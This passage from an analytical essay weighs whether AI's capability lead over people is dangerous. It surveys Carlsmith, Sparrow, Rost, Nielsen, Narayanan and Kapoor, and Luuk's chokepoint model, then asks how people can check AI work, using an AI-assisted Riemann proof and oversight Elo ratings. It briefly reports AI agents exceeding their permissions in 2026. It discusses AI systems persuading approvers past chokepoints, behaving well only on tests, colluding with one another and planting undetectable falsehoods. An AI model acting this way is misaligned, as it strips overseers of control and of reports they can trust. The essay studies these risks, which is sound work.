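Neither total is precise. When Carlsmith put low and high values into the original calculation, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Rohin Shah, in the *Alignment Newsletter*, first got 3% with his own numbers, then decided that he had set the fourth premise too low and that 4% was closer. He attributed the remaining difference from Carlsmith's 5% mainly to his own greater optimism about remedies. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects to the method itself. It argues that people will underestimate the risk if they ask what has to happen for a catastrophe rather than what has to happen for humanity to reach a safe position. People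 also hesitate to give any premise a probability near 100%, so every added premise tends to lower the product. Carlsmith again got about 5% with a three-premise version, but by then he was used to thinking in terms of six and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

Carlsmith's calculation may also be biased the other way. He says the people he talks to most about the subject are heavily selected for being worried about it. The calculation is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for settling how likely a catastrophe is.

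### Testing the comparison with gorillas

Much of the argument's intuitive force comes from what humans have done to other species. Among other animals, however, intelligence has little to do with which species controls which. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't dominate them, and Carlsmith makes the same point about chimpanzees and mice. It is plausible that intelligence brings control only once a species can invent new tools and pass on what it learns, but humans are the only example.

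Passing on knowledge may matter more than individual intelligence. According to Carlsmith, a single human without education or help would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. People dominate the planet because they cooperate in large groups and inherit the discoveries of earlier generations, so a machine that outthinks one person lacks most of what made humans powerful. Defenders of the comparison can reply that AI systems learn from much of humanity's written knowledge during training, and that thousands of copies can work together. That is a good reply, but it means comparing humanity with a whole society of AI systems, which would have to do what firms and governments do.

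The most important difference is that people make AI systems, whereas gorillas had no part in making humans. Developers choose what an AI system learns from, test how it behaves, and can withdraw it if they dislike the results. Customers add to this selection, since most won't pay for an assistant that works against them. If gorillas had spent thousands of generations breeding only the humans who protected the forest, they would have much less to fear from us.

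Developers can select AI systems only for behaviour they can observe, such as how the systems act on tests. They don't directly control or fully understand the goals that produce that behaviour. Evolution favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but it produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception. Similarly, AI systems selected for behaving well on tests might behave well only on tests.

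The two sides therefore disagree about how well training shapes a system's goals in untested situations, and we can't learn that from the history of other species. The gorilla comparison does show that a less capable group can lose control of its future to a more capable one that bears it no ill will. Carlsmith seems to value the comparison in this limited way. AI Impacts quotes him as calling the argument "very far from airtight" while liking it as an intuition, and in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* he still describes AI companies as learning to build something like a second advanced species.

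### Sparrow on friendly masters

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that a superintelligent AI would be a disaster for people even if it had good intentions. He relies on Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, in which one party *dominates* another if it can interfere in the other's choices as it pleases, even if it never does. A slave is therefore unfree even if the master never gives an order. On this view, a friendly superintelligence would dominate people because it could overrule them whenever it liked, as owners can with their pets.

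Sparrow argues that people would not be free under a superintelligence even if it always asked them what they wanted and then did it. A democratic government also listens to its citizens, but they are free only because they can remove it if it stops listening, and people couldn't remove a superintelligence. He doubts that developers could make a system that is incapable of wanting to harm anyone. He also warns that a system with a fixed idea of human interests could drift away from what people want.

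If Sparrow is right, there is no need to estimate how likely misalignment is. Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, explains this with an analogy to flying. Passengers accept a small risk of a crash because flights normally end well. If the best possible outcome were a hijacking and a safe release a few days later, they would refuse to board, however small the risk of a crash.

Luck objects that Sparrow's argument would also give us a reason to hope that there is no God, even a good one. He also argues that domination is sometimes worth accepting. If a future humanity, corrupted by luxury, set out to destroy every other civilisation in the galaxy, he thinks it would be better if a friendly AI could stop it. Parents also dominate their children, and taking away all of that power would deprive children of the care and closeness they need. Luck concludes that we should want as much freedom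 as possible, but not so much that nobody could stop us for the right reasons.

These examples show that a loss of freedom can be worth accepting, but they don't show that nothing is lost. Children also grow up and escape their parents' power, whereas people who keep falling further behind an AI system can't expect to escape its power. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of master.

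A more damaging objection is that Sparrow takes the link between intelligence and power from other writers on superintelligence, who claim that a far more intelligent system could defeat any attempt to limit it. A system that can't act on the world can't dominate anyone, however intelligent it is. So unless a large enough lead always brings power that people can't take back, Sparrow's argument doesn't support the view that the gap is harmful by itself.

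### Governing something far more capable

People already depend on experts and institutions more capable than they are. Few patients could perform their own surgery, and few members of parliament could run a central bank. If this dependence is compatible with freedom and safety, dependence on AI might be too.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Tony Rost, 2026) examines why the existing arrangements work. Legislators may know less about monetary policy than central bankers do, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bankers in public and appoint new ones. Ancient Rome gave dictators sweeping powers in emergencies for up to six months, and Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days in 458 BC. The arrangement worked because a dictator lived among people who could tell whether he was exceeding his powers and punish him if he was.

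Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, argues that all such arrangements depend on *cognitive comparability*, a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. When the two sides are comparable, one safeguard can make up for the failure of another. For example, if a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still replace its governor. When one side is far more capable, Rost expects the safeguards to fail together, because they all depend on the overseers' ability to judge what they see.

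Safeguards used together stop far more abuses if they fail independently. Suppose there are three safeguards and each misses 30% of abuses. Only about 3% of abuses get past all three if the failures are independent, but 30% do if all three miss the same abuses, which is no better than having one safeguard.

Rost then imagines an AI system that is far more capable than any human institution and has a limited role in government. It tries to do its job, people have the legal right to overrule it, and its mandate needs regular renewal. He applies six tests of acceptable authority and finds that the arrangement fails four of them for structural reasons.

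He thinks better institutions might fix two of these failures. The first is that the system's role could grow without limit, even though each step is voluntary, because legislators have a good reason to give it more responsibility every time it does well. An independent body could police the boundaries of that role. The second is that relying on one system means a single fault could be catastrophic. Using several systems that check one another would reduce this danger. He argues that the other two failures call for new political theory. Democratic governments are supposed to justify their decisions with reasons that citizens can follow, which is impossible if no human can follow the system's reasons. Citizens are also supposed to be able to challenge those decisions, and it is unclear what would count as a meaningful challenge to a far more capable system.

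One objection is that Rost has assumed his conclusion. He takes his tests from theories that require citizens to understand and challenge their rulers, then applies them to a system that he has defined as far beyond its overseers. He replies that he hasn't rigged the tests, because they give mixed results for courts, central banks and the European Union. But his definition of a "radical" gap is part of the problem. He defines it as starting where overseers can no longer judge the system well enough for the safeguards to work, so the safeguards fail by definition once the gap is radical. We still need to know how far ahead an AI system has to be before this happens, and we can't learn that from his argument.

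The comparison with experts suggests that people could have grounds to trust an AI system even if it were very far ahead of them. Airline passengers understand little about flying, but they can rely on the airline's safety record, on inspections by other experts and on the pilot's own wish to survive. An AI system could also build up a record, and rival AI systems could inspect its work. Rost accepts that using several systems would change some of his conclusions, and that the problem of justification would be much easier if the AI's reasoning were only hard to access, rather than beyond human understanding. But a passenger's trust depends on competent inspectors, and rival AI systems might share the same faults or cooperate with one another.

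Rost mostly treats the gap as one contributor to harm. The harm in his example also requires somebody to have given the system authority, which people could decline to do. But once a system has that authority, the remaining safeguards would fail if the gap were large enough, which is the basis for the claim that the gap is dangerous by itself.

### Nielsen on power in human hands

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen thinks the debate about artificial superintelligence (ASI) pays too much attention to whether AI systems will escape human control. He thinks the danger is the power such systems confer, whoever uses it.

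His example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had recruited more than 10,000 people by the mid-1990s, some of them with scientific training. Its leaders tried to bring about the end of the world, and the cult produced large amounts of the nerve gas sarin. Its attacks killed dozens and affected thousands, but achieved far less than the leaders wanted. A superintelligent adviser might make up for a similar group's incompetence.

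Nielsen connects this to the possibility that there may be some technology, cheap and easy to make and use, that could destroy civilisation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this the vulnerable world hypothesis. Nobody knows of such a technology today, but if one is possible, AI that greatly speeds up science will probably help people find it sooner.

Developers can train AI systems to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen doesn't expect this protection to last, because armies and open-source groups will disagree with companies about what to forbid, and removing safeguards can be cheap. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. Nielsen also argues that much alignment research increases the danger, because it makes AI products more attractive and so speeds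 up the development of more powerful ones.

Nielsen also gives what he considers the best reply to his argument, which is that societies usually let people innovate and then deal with problems as they appear. Countries responded to the hole in the ozone layer, for example, by agreeing to phase out the chemicals that caused it. Societies could control laboratory equipment, screen orders for genetic material and use the police and intelligence services, all with the help of AI. In a postscript he adds that if someone in 5000 BCE had been told that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power, they would have expected universal ruin. Instead, people developed the rule of law and better forms of government.

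Nielsen agrees that this approach has handled thousands of innovations, and he expects it to keep working in the short term. But he fears that very capable AI will eventually produce dangerous technologies faster than institutions can adapt. Tests that compare AI systems with individual people provide little evidence about how quickly AI will produce such technologies or how quickly institutions will adapt.

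The danger Nielsen describes doesn't require AI to be ahead of people. He considers proposals to raise human intelligence with brain implants or genetic engineering. These would narrow the gap, but he thinks they would probably increase the risk, because more intelligent people could also discover catastrophic weapons. On his account the gap is at most a sign of risk. The progress that puts AI further ahead also makes more destructive power available, and the danger comes from that power.

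## How far greater capability turns into power

Sparrow, like Yudkowsky and Soares, assumes that an AI system far more capable than people would also be far more powerful. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, doubts that power follows from capability. If intelligence means the ability to achieve your goals across many areas, he writes, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract ideas, the people who run the world aren't the most intelligent. Richard Trevithick, for example, invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty.

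Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work with you. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate. Patel doesn't deny that an AI system could have a politician's skills and drives, but he thinks the skills developers now train for, such as programming, are only weakly connected to power. But he thinks intelligence makes whole societies more powerful, and that Britain's many inventors like Richard Trevithick helped it build an empire. He therefore expects automated firms to beat everyone else through ordinary capitalist competition, rather than one AI system to outthink everybody.

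The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses "power" to mean anything, such as money, that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals. A system with a high test score may find power in this sense easier to get, though the score itself isn't power. How much easier depends on the obstacles the system faces.

### The normal-technology view

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject the view of it as a separate species. They divide intelligence into capability and power. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary, they expect people and organisations to keep most control, while a growing share of human work consists of directing AI systems.

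In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that greater capability doesn't automatically give an AI system more power. Many limits on a system's power lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. If a bank requires a second signature on every large transfer, a more capable program still needs that signature. Harms and benefits also arise when people use a system rather than when a developer builds it, so companies, regulators and users have many chances to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor also think human ability comes from mastering tools rather than from biology, so progress in AI can make people more capable too.

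They conclude that people can control AI systems without solving alignment, and add that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". That now looks too optimistic, because agents at leading AI companies exceeded their permissions several times in 2026. The bank's second signature is a safeguard only if the program can't forge it or change the rule that requires it.

In a World Bank talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan sorted the limits on human ability into three kinds. In chess people lack computing power, and in medical research they lack knowledge. In writing the limit is intrinsic, presumably because an essay can only get so good. Machines can far outperform people at chess, but he thinks most tasks aren't like chess. He and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their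 own interests. A June 2026 study in which AI systems out-persuaded debate champions seems to weaken the second prediction, though winning an argument is easier than getting someone to act against their own interests.

Narayanan restated the case in a July 2026 keynote that AI as Normal Technology published. He described four stages between a new capability and its full effect on society: models improve, companies turn them into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. He compared the last stage, which is slow, with the electrification of factories. His earlier World Bank slides illustrated how far use can lag behind access: about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

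Narayanan changed his emphasis when he made an exception for recursive self-improvement in the keynote. In the 2025 guide, he and Kapoor had said that their view would survive self-improvement, because a better design doesn't remove external bottlenecks. They conceded only in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. That concession is now part of the main claim, although Narayanan says he isn't very worried about it. Others worry more. METR thinks AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full self-improvement might make people more likely to lose control.

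An AI system that improved itself would still need the bank's second signature. But slow adoption protects people partly by giving them years to notice problems and write rules, and AI systems that improved much faster would leave them less time. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that adoption is slow but treats this as a fact about institutions rather than about AI. If that is right, institutions could remove the protection by deciding to move faster, even if the technology stayed the same.

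### Luuk's model

Hendrik Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tries to put the distinction into mathematics. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, separates three factors:

- **Intelligence** ($I$) is skill at choosing hypotheses that turn out to be right. One system is more intelligent than another if more of its proposals pass an agreed test when both have the same knowledge and computing budget.
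- **Knowledge** ($K$) is what a system can look up with the permissions it started with. Anything it would have to learn by experiment or by hacking doesn't count.
- **Control** ($C$) is the set of actions a system can carry out, given its permissions, tools, physical access and authorisations.

He scores each factor from 0 to 1 and writes a system's total competence as

$$IKC + KC + C.$$

The first term stands for new discoveries, the second for following known procedures, and the third for authority alone, as when a dictator of ordinary ability does enormous harm. Every term contains $C$, so a system with no control has no effect, however intelligent it is. If control and knowledge stay fixed, increasing intelligence can raise the total by at most half. Luuk calls the sum an accounting device, not a calibrated law. The sum reflects his view that control matters most, so it isn't evidence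 for that view.

Luuk's argument about knowledge is more persuasive. Archimedes was probably as gifted as Einstein, but he couldn't have discovered relativity, because he lacked calculus and the results of experiments that nobody would perform for two thousand years. He thinks a superintelligence would face the same problem. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012, and however much more they had thought about it, they would still have needed a particle accelerator.

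To estimate how much intelligence can speed up discovery, he imagines an agent choosing which of many hypotheses to test next. A share $r$ of them are productive. With probability $\beta$ the agent recognises the best one, and otherwise it picks at random. The chance that its next test is productive is therefore $\beta + (1-\beta)r$. For a more intelligent agent with $\beta_H$ and a less intelligent one with $\beta_L$, the speed-up is

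$$M = \frac{\beta_H + (1-\beta_H)\,r}{\beta_L + (1-\beta_L)\,r}$$

where $M$ is how many times sooner the more intelligent agent can expect its next productive test. Take $\beta_H = 0.9$ and $\beta_L = 0.1$. If half the options are productive, $M$ is 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7. If a tenth are, it is 0.91/0.19, or about 4.8. As productive options become rarer still, $M$ approaches 0.9/0.1 = 9 but never exceeds it. When good options are common, a poor judge soon finds one by luck. When they are very rare, luck hardly helps and only the difference in judgement counts.

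Luuk stresses that this ceiling doesn't depend on how hard the task is. That is true in the formula, where $\beta$ is fixed, but harder problems would probably lower people's $\beta$. Eighty years of failed attempts at Erdős's conjecture, for example, suggest that human $\beta$ was very low there. With a $\beta_L$ of 0.009 the ceiling is 100, and with 0.0009 it is 1,000. Nobody has measured $\beta$ for a scientist or for an AI system, so the figure of 9 illustrates the formula and is not an estimate of how far AI could outpace people.

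### What the simulations found

Luuk then simulated agents searching through 100 real hypotheses, some of which an agent can test only after confirming others. In the four scenarios below, the agent starts with 10% of the knowledge and faces nine worthless hypotheses for every real one. A digital test takes one unit of time and a physical test takes 100.

Two of the scenarios include *chokepoints*, steps that no actor can pass without an outside authorisation or a slow physical process. Luuk placed them at the ten hypotheses that unlock the most other hypotheses. Testing one of these takes 20 times as long as usual in the digital setting and 5 times as long in the physical one. The table gives the average time over 100 runs that an agent needed to make every available gain.

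| Setting | Regular agent ($\beta$ = 0.1) | Superintelligent agent ($\beta$ = 0.9) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6× |
| Digital with chokepoints | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8× |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9× |
| Physical with chokepoints | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5× |

Slow physical tests limit how quickly an agent can finish. Even an agent with perfect judgement needed 902 units of time in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one.

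Chokepoints cut the superintelligent agent's digital advantage from 8.6× to 2.8×, and Luuk concludes that they slow down intelligent agents disproportionately. This is true only of the ratio, since the chokepoints added about 41 units to the superintelligent agent's time and 56 to the regular agent's. Adding similar amounts to a small number and a large one brings their ratio closer to 1. The superintelligent agent with chokepoints still finished well before the regular agent without them. For safety, the delay matters more than the ratio. A delay of 41 units gives people 41 minutes to react if each test takes a minute, and more than nine months if each takes a week.

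The simulations also don't show that restricting control works better than limiting intelligence. In the digital setting, chokepoints lengthened the superintelligent agent's search from 10.5 units to 51.5, but replacing it with the regular agent lengthened the search to 90.3. Luuk acknowledges that lower intelligence delays progress in every scenario. His case for focusing on control rests on other arguments, which are reasonable but not tested by the simulations: a weakened system is less useful, another developer may build the stronger one anyway, and a system of modest intelligence can still do great damage if people give it enough control.

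Luuk's claim that withholding knowledge slows even a superintelligent agent has less support. In a different scenario with digital-speed tests, the agent started with 70% of the knowledge and took 13.1 units, longer than the 10.5 it needed when it started with 10%, though the two scenarios also differ in other ways. He mentions a direct comparison in which less knowledge did lengthen the search, but he doesn't present the data.

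All of this comes from one toy model by Luuk, who says it isn't an empirical model of real AI systems. The minimum time depends on his assumption that a test takes equally long whoever designs it. A very capable system might find a shortcut, such as a computer simulation that replaces most wind-tunnel tests. Luuk replies that somebody would first have to check the shortcut against slow experiments. He concedes that later tests could be much faster, and that his own simulations leave out this speedup.

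The results for chokepoints depend on the assumption that no agent can forge an authorisation or find a way around one. Every simulated authorisation also arrives eventually, whereas a real committee can refuse. Real chokepoints could therefore be much weaker or much stronger than the simulated ones. Luuk also has each agent run one test at a time, which is a poor description of how people use AI.

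### Short tests and thousands of copies

Luuk accepts that his argument is weakest for purely digital work, because a program can try thousands of ways into a computer network in the time a chemist takes to make one compound. He also accepts that his safeguards can't stop an agent that gets past them and acts before anyone responds, for example by transferring money at machine speed. He therefore wants to put "physics in the loop", for instance by requiring a physical key or several people's approval before a digital system does anything critical.

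A developer can also run many copies of a model at once, which adds to the difference. Suppose a thousand copies each work five times as fast as a person, around the clock instead of 40 hours a week. Together they would do the work of 21,000 people, if the developer could afford the computing power and the copies didn't interfere with each other's work.

Copies also break the ceiling in Luuk's formula. If a tenth of the options are productive, one agent with $\beta = 0.9$ chooses a productive option 91% of the time. An agent with $\beta = 0.1$ does so only 19% of the time. But if twenty copies of the weaker agent choose independently and run their tests at once, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

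$$1 - 0.81^{20} \approx 98.5\%.$$

Twenty mediocre copies would therefore do better than one brilliant agent, though they would need twenty tests instead of one. Luuk makes a similar point when he writes that massive trial and error would dominate if tests were cheap and fast. He replies that more copies don't make any single test shorter. Ten month-long experiments that each depend on the previous result take ten months, however many copies there are. Running thousands of physical experiments at once would also require laboratories, money and permission, which are themselves forms of control. This reply works well for drug development but much less well for hacking, where an extra test takes almost no time or money.

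A reader of Patel's essay questioned his account of power because AI systems can be copied. Politicians depend on other people because no one person has every skill. An AI system might combine a great physicist's knowledge with a politician's understanding of people, and thousands of its copies could pursue the same goals together. The copies might then need less of the trust that Patel considers essential. They would still need computers and a way to act on the world, and people currently control both.

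### How chokepoints disappear

A chokepoint protects people only while somebody keeps it in place. Luuk says one obstacle to his proposals is commercial pressure to give AI systems more freedom and to weaken approvals that cause delay. This pressure is likely to grow as AI improves. If an engineer takes ten working days to prepare a change and a safety committee takes one more to approve it, approval takes up 9% of the total time. If an AI system prepares the same change in an hour, approval takes up almost 90%, and the committee begins to look like the main cause of delay.

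In Luuk's digital scenarios, removing the chokepoints also shortens the search, by 38% for the regular agent and 80% for the superintelligent agent. The further ahead an AI system is, the more its owner gains by removing the safeguards around it, so a widening gap can weaken oversight even if the AI system behaves perfectly.

But expensive delays can last for decades. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points out that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost. Doctors who want to hand decisions to a chatbot face malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulations. An approval rule inside a software company has no such backing, and a manager may be able to drop it in an afternoon. Chokepoints probably last longest where the law requires them, and are easiest to remove where they are required only by the firm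 that pays for the delay.

An AI system could also get past a chokepoint by persuading someone to let it through. Luuk proposes dividing authority so that no single conversation is enough. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of persuading any one employee, and an action needs the approval of two employees who decide independently. Each request then has a 1% chance of success, but a system that could make 1,000 requests to different pairs would almost certainly succeed at least once. If the company locked it out after three failures, its chance of succeeding would be about 3%. These chances would be higher if the second employee tends to trust the first one's judgement.

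Some pessimists believe that every complex system has a flaw that leads to complete control, and that a superintelligence would find it. Luuk agrees that, if so, restricting control would be futile and only alignment could help. But he denies that this follows from superintelligence alone. The AI would also have to get the access it needs and exploit the flaw before defenders react. Whether it can do that depends on the particular bank or power grid, so it can't be inferred from a capability score.

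### What to record alongside a capability score

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define a "capability–control gap" as the capability of AI systems minus society's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. They admit that neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate the difference. They add that safeguards may remain adequate as the gap widens, and that an arrangement may already be unsafe even if the gap stays the same. They recommend examining the actions people permit a system to take, the possible consequences, and how well authorisation, monitoring and intervention work.

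Two imaginary uses of the same model illustrate what a judge should find out. The capability score is identical in both.

| Fact to collect | Adviser to a drug laboratory | Administrator of a cloud service |
|---|---|---|
| What can it do without approval? | Suggest molecules | Create accounts, move data, change permissions |
| How long does one test take? | Weeks | Seconds |
| How many copies can work at once? | As many as the laboratory can test for | Thousands |
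| Who has to approve an important step? | The head of the laboratory, later a regulator | Nobody, if the credentials are valid |
| How long would it take to notice and stop a harmful action? | Days, before anyone makes the compound | Hours, after the change has taken effect |

The cloud administrator has far more power, although it is no more capable. Its greatest danger is that it can act faster than staff can detect harm. If a harmful change takes effect in seconds and staff need three hours to notice it, monitoring can only help them repair the damage.

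A judge should also ask whether the system can extend its own permissions, because if it can, the first row of the table may soon be out of date. It also helps to know how often approvers refuse requests and whether they are independent of the people who profit from speed. The answers should be dated, because a company that required two approvals for every change in January may require one by June, and none for changes that its AI system has labelled routine.

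## Whether people can check work they could not do themselves

Approval protects nobody if the reviewer can't tell good work from bad. As AI systems become more capable relative to people, reviewers will see more work that they could not have produced. How well their approval protects against bad work will then depend on how much easier the work is to check than to do.

Checking work is often far easier than doing it. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole factored $2^{67}-1$ into 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. He reportedly spent his Sundays for three years finding these factors, because he had to search through an enormous number of candidates. But anyone can check his answer in an hour by multiplying the two factors by hand.

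Whether people can check work also depends on what the producer hands over. If Cole had claimed to know the factors without giving them, nobody could have confirmed it without repeating the search. It is also easier to confirm a fault than to confirm that there are none. One input that crashes a program proves that it has a bug, but a thousand successful runs don't prove that it has none.

Checking loses much of its advantage when nobody can say exactly what counts as success, when results take years to arrive, or when the producer wants to mislead the checker. These problems affect pure mathematics less than most work, so the recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows what people can check under nearly ideal conditions.

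### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many prime numbers there are below a given number $x$. For one million it gives about 78,630, and the true count is 78,498. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the errors in such estimates to the zeta function,

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

where $s$ is a complex number, with a real and an imaginary part. The sum works only when the real part is above 1, but there is a standard way to extend the function to every other value except 1 itself. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann's hypothesis was that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. If so, the error in the estimate never grows much faster than $\sqrt{x}$.

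On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof in a four-page note. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. That is probably more Lean code than people had ever written, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. At ten seconds a line, someone working 2,000 hours a year would need almost 24 years to read it.

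Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge chose the approach, starting from a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and Claude supplied key steps. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

A day after the announcement, two organisations certified that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". They were the Lean Focused Research Organization, a non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean. The people checking the proof had to establish three things to reach that verdict.

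1. **Every step follows from earlier ones.** A small part of Lean called the kernel tests this, and all 175,187 files passed. Lean has had bugs in the past, so the checkers also ran programs that other people had written in other programming languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Two of the programs, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

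2. **The code proves the right statement.** Lean confirms only that an argument establishes the statement in the file, and that statement could be subtly different from Riemann's. People had prepared for this. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe a project that put a formal statement of the hypothesis into Mathlib more than a year before anyone had a proof. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

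3. **The proof has no hidden assumptions.** The checkers found that it doesn't rely on any unproven claim beyond the accepted rules of logic and mathematics.

The iXBT article *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reported that some additional checks were still running on 22 November, including a second pass of the official kernel over a complete copy of the proof. The finished checks had found no errors, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo got the same result when he repeated them. The proof could still be wrong if all the programs share a fault, but that is much less likely than a mistake in an ordinary long proof. Mathematicians have certified the 17 million lines but are still working through a rival draft of about 900 pages, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and considers far from ready.

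The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis since 2000, but has not decided whether to award the prize for the claimed AI proof. Its rules require a qualifying publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. "The rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era," said its president, Martin Bridson, quoted in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. Bridson called the announcement historic but expects the journey to real understanding to be "long and difficult", according to HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*.

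Alpöge doesn't fully understand the proof either. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he warned in a footnote that his own summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense". Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, expects an argument good enough for the computer will also satisfy him, but says he still has to do the work of understanding it. Many mathematicians want to know how the AI produced the proof and whether it developed new concepts. When they examined OpenAI's proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, they found many familiar ideas. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford says people had toyed with these ideas but perhaps lacked "the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity" to combine them.

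Mathematicians may understand the proof fairly soon. On 25 November a team at Anthropic released a version with only 76,000 lines, which would take about five weeks to read at ten seconds a line, and Rubinstein has written guides to both versions. Mathematicians can already use the result, since many theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis now hold without that condition. But the certificate doesn't help anyone adapt the method to another problem or guess which similar conjectures are true.

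People could establish that the proof was correct without understanding it because the hypothesis had an exact formal statement. They didn't need to be nearly as good at number theory as Claude. The kernel checks proofs without any skill in number theory, and a longer proof takes more time to check but no more skill. For work of this kind, AI could move much further ahead of people without making its results harder to trust.

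### Work without a formal statement

A formal check is only as good as the specification it uses. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts lists. Its specification says that each number in the output must be at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The company can fix this by also requiring the output to contain the same numbers as the input. But nobody knows how to write a complete specification for a fair contract or an honest summary, so a reviewer has to judge the work itself. METR needed human judges for the same reason when it asked models to design new tests.

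Even in mathematics, plenty of AI work is released without a full formal check. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, note that OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on 6 October, many but not all with Lean proofs. The company withdrew three a day later, after a sign error was found. On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper on the equations of fluid flow. The paper depended on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released.

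Slow feedback makes checking harder even when everyone agrees on the goal. A doctor may need ten years to find out whether an AI system's advice prevented heart attacks, and by then the developer will have replaced the system many times. Reviewers can look at early signs such as blood pressure instead, but a system trained to improve those signs may do so without preventing heart attacks.

Work is hardest to check when the writer wants to mislead, because spot checks that are good at finding careless mistakes can easily miss a deliberate falsehood. Suppose a reviewer has time to read 5% of a long report. If it contains 100 honest mistakes scattered at random, she has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one. If it contains a single deliberate falsehood, her chance is 5%, or less if the writer can guess which pages she will read.

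The Lean groups guarded against deception. Lean files can contain code that runs while a computer processes them, so the groups checked an inert copy of the proof, which isolated the checkers from anything malicious in the original files. Several AI agents exceeded their permissions in 2026, so other reviewers would be sensible to take similar care.

AI's lead tends to grow fastest where people can best verify the results, because developers can train models most effectively on tasks with automatic scoring. This pattern is reassuring up to a point. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. If he is right, the pattern is less reassuring than it looks, because it is easy to check whether a new model scores higher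 on a programming test but much harder to check whether it has the goals its developers intended.

### Overseers who are behind

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight of a system that might cheat as a contest in which one AI model, the overseer, tries to catch or stop another. Each model gets an Elo rating for each role, based on its wins and losses. Under the formula used in chess, an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent on the task succeeds only 9% of the time.

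Someone with less general ability isn't always worse at a particular task. Engels and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by bringing the count to 1, then 6, 11, 16 and 21. Anyone who knows this and moves first will beat a superintelligence, because more intelligence can't improve on perfect play.

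A task can also favour the checker, as multiplication favours the person who checks Cole's factors. Suppose each extra point of general ability is worth one point on the task for both sides, and the task gives the overseer a fixed head start. The formula then gives these chances of success:

| Overseer's deficit in general ability | No head start | 400-point head start | 800-point head start |
|---|---|---|---|
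| 0 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 400 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 800 | 1% | 9% | 50% |

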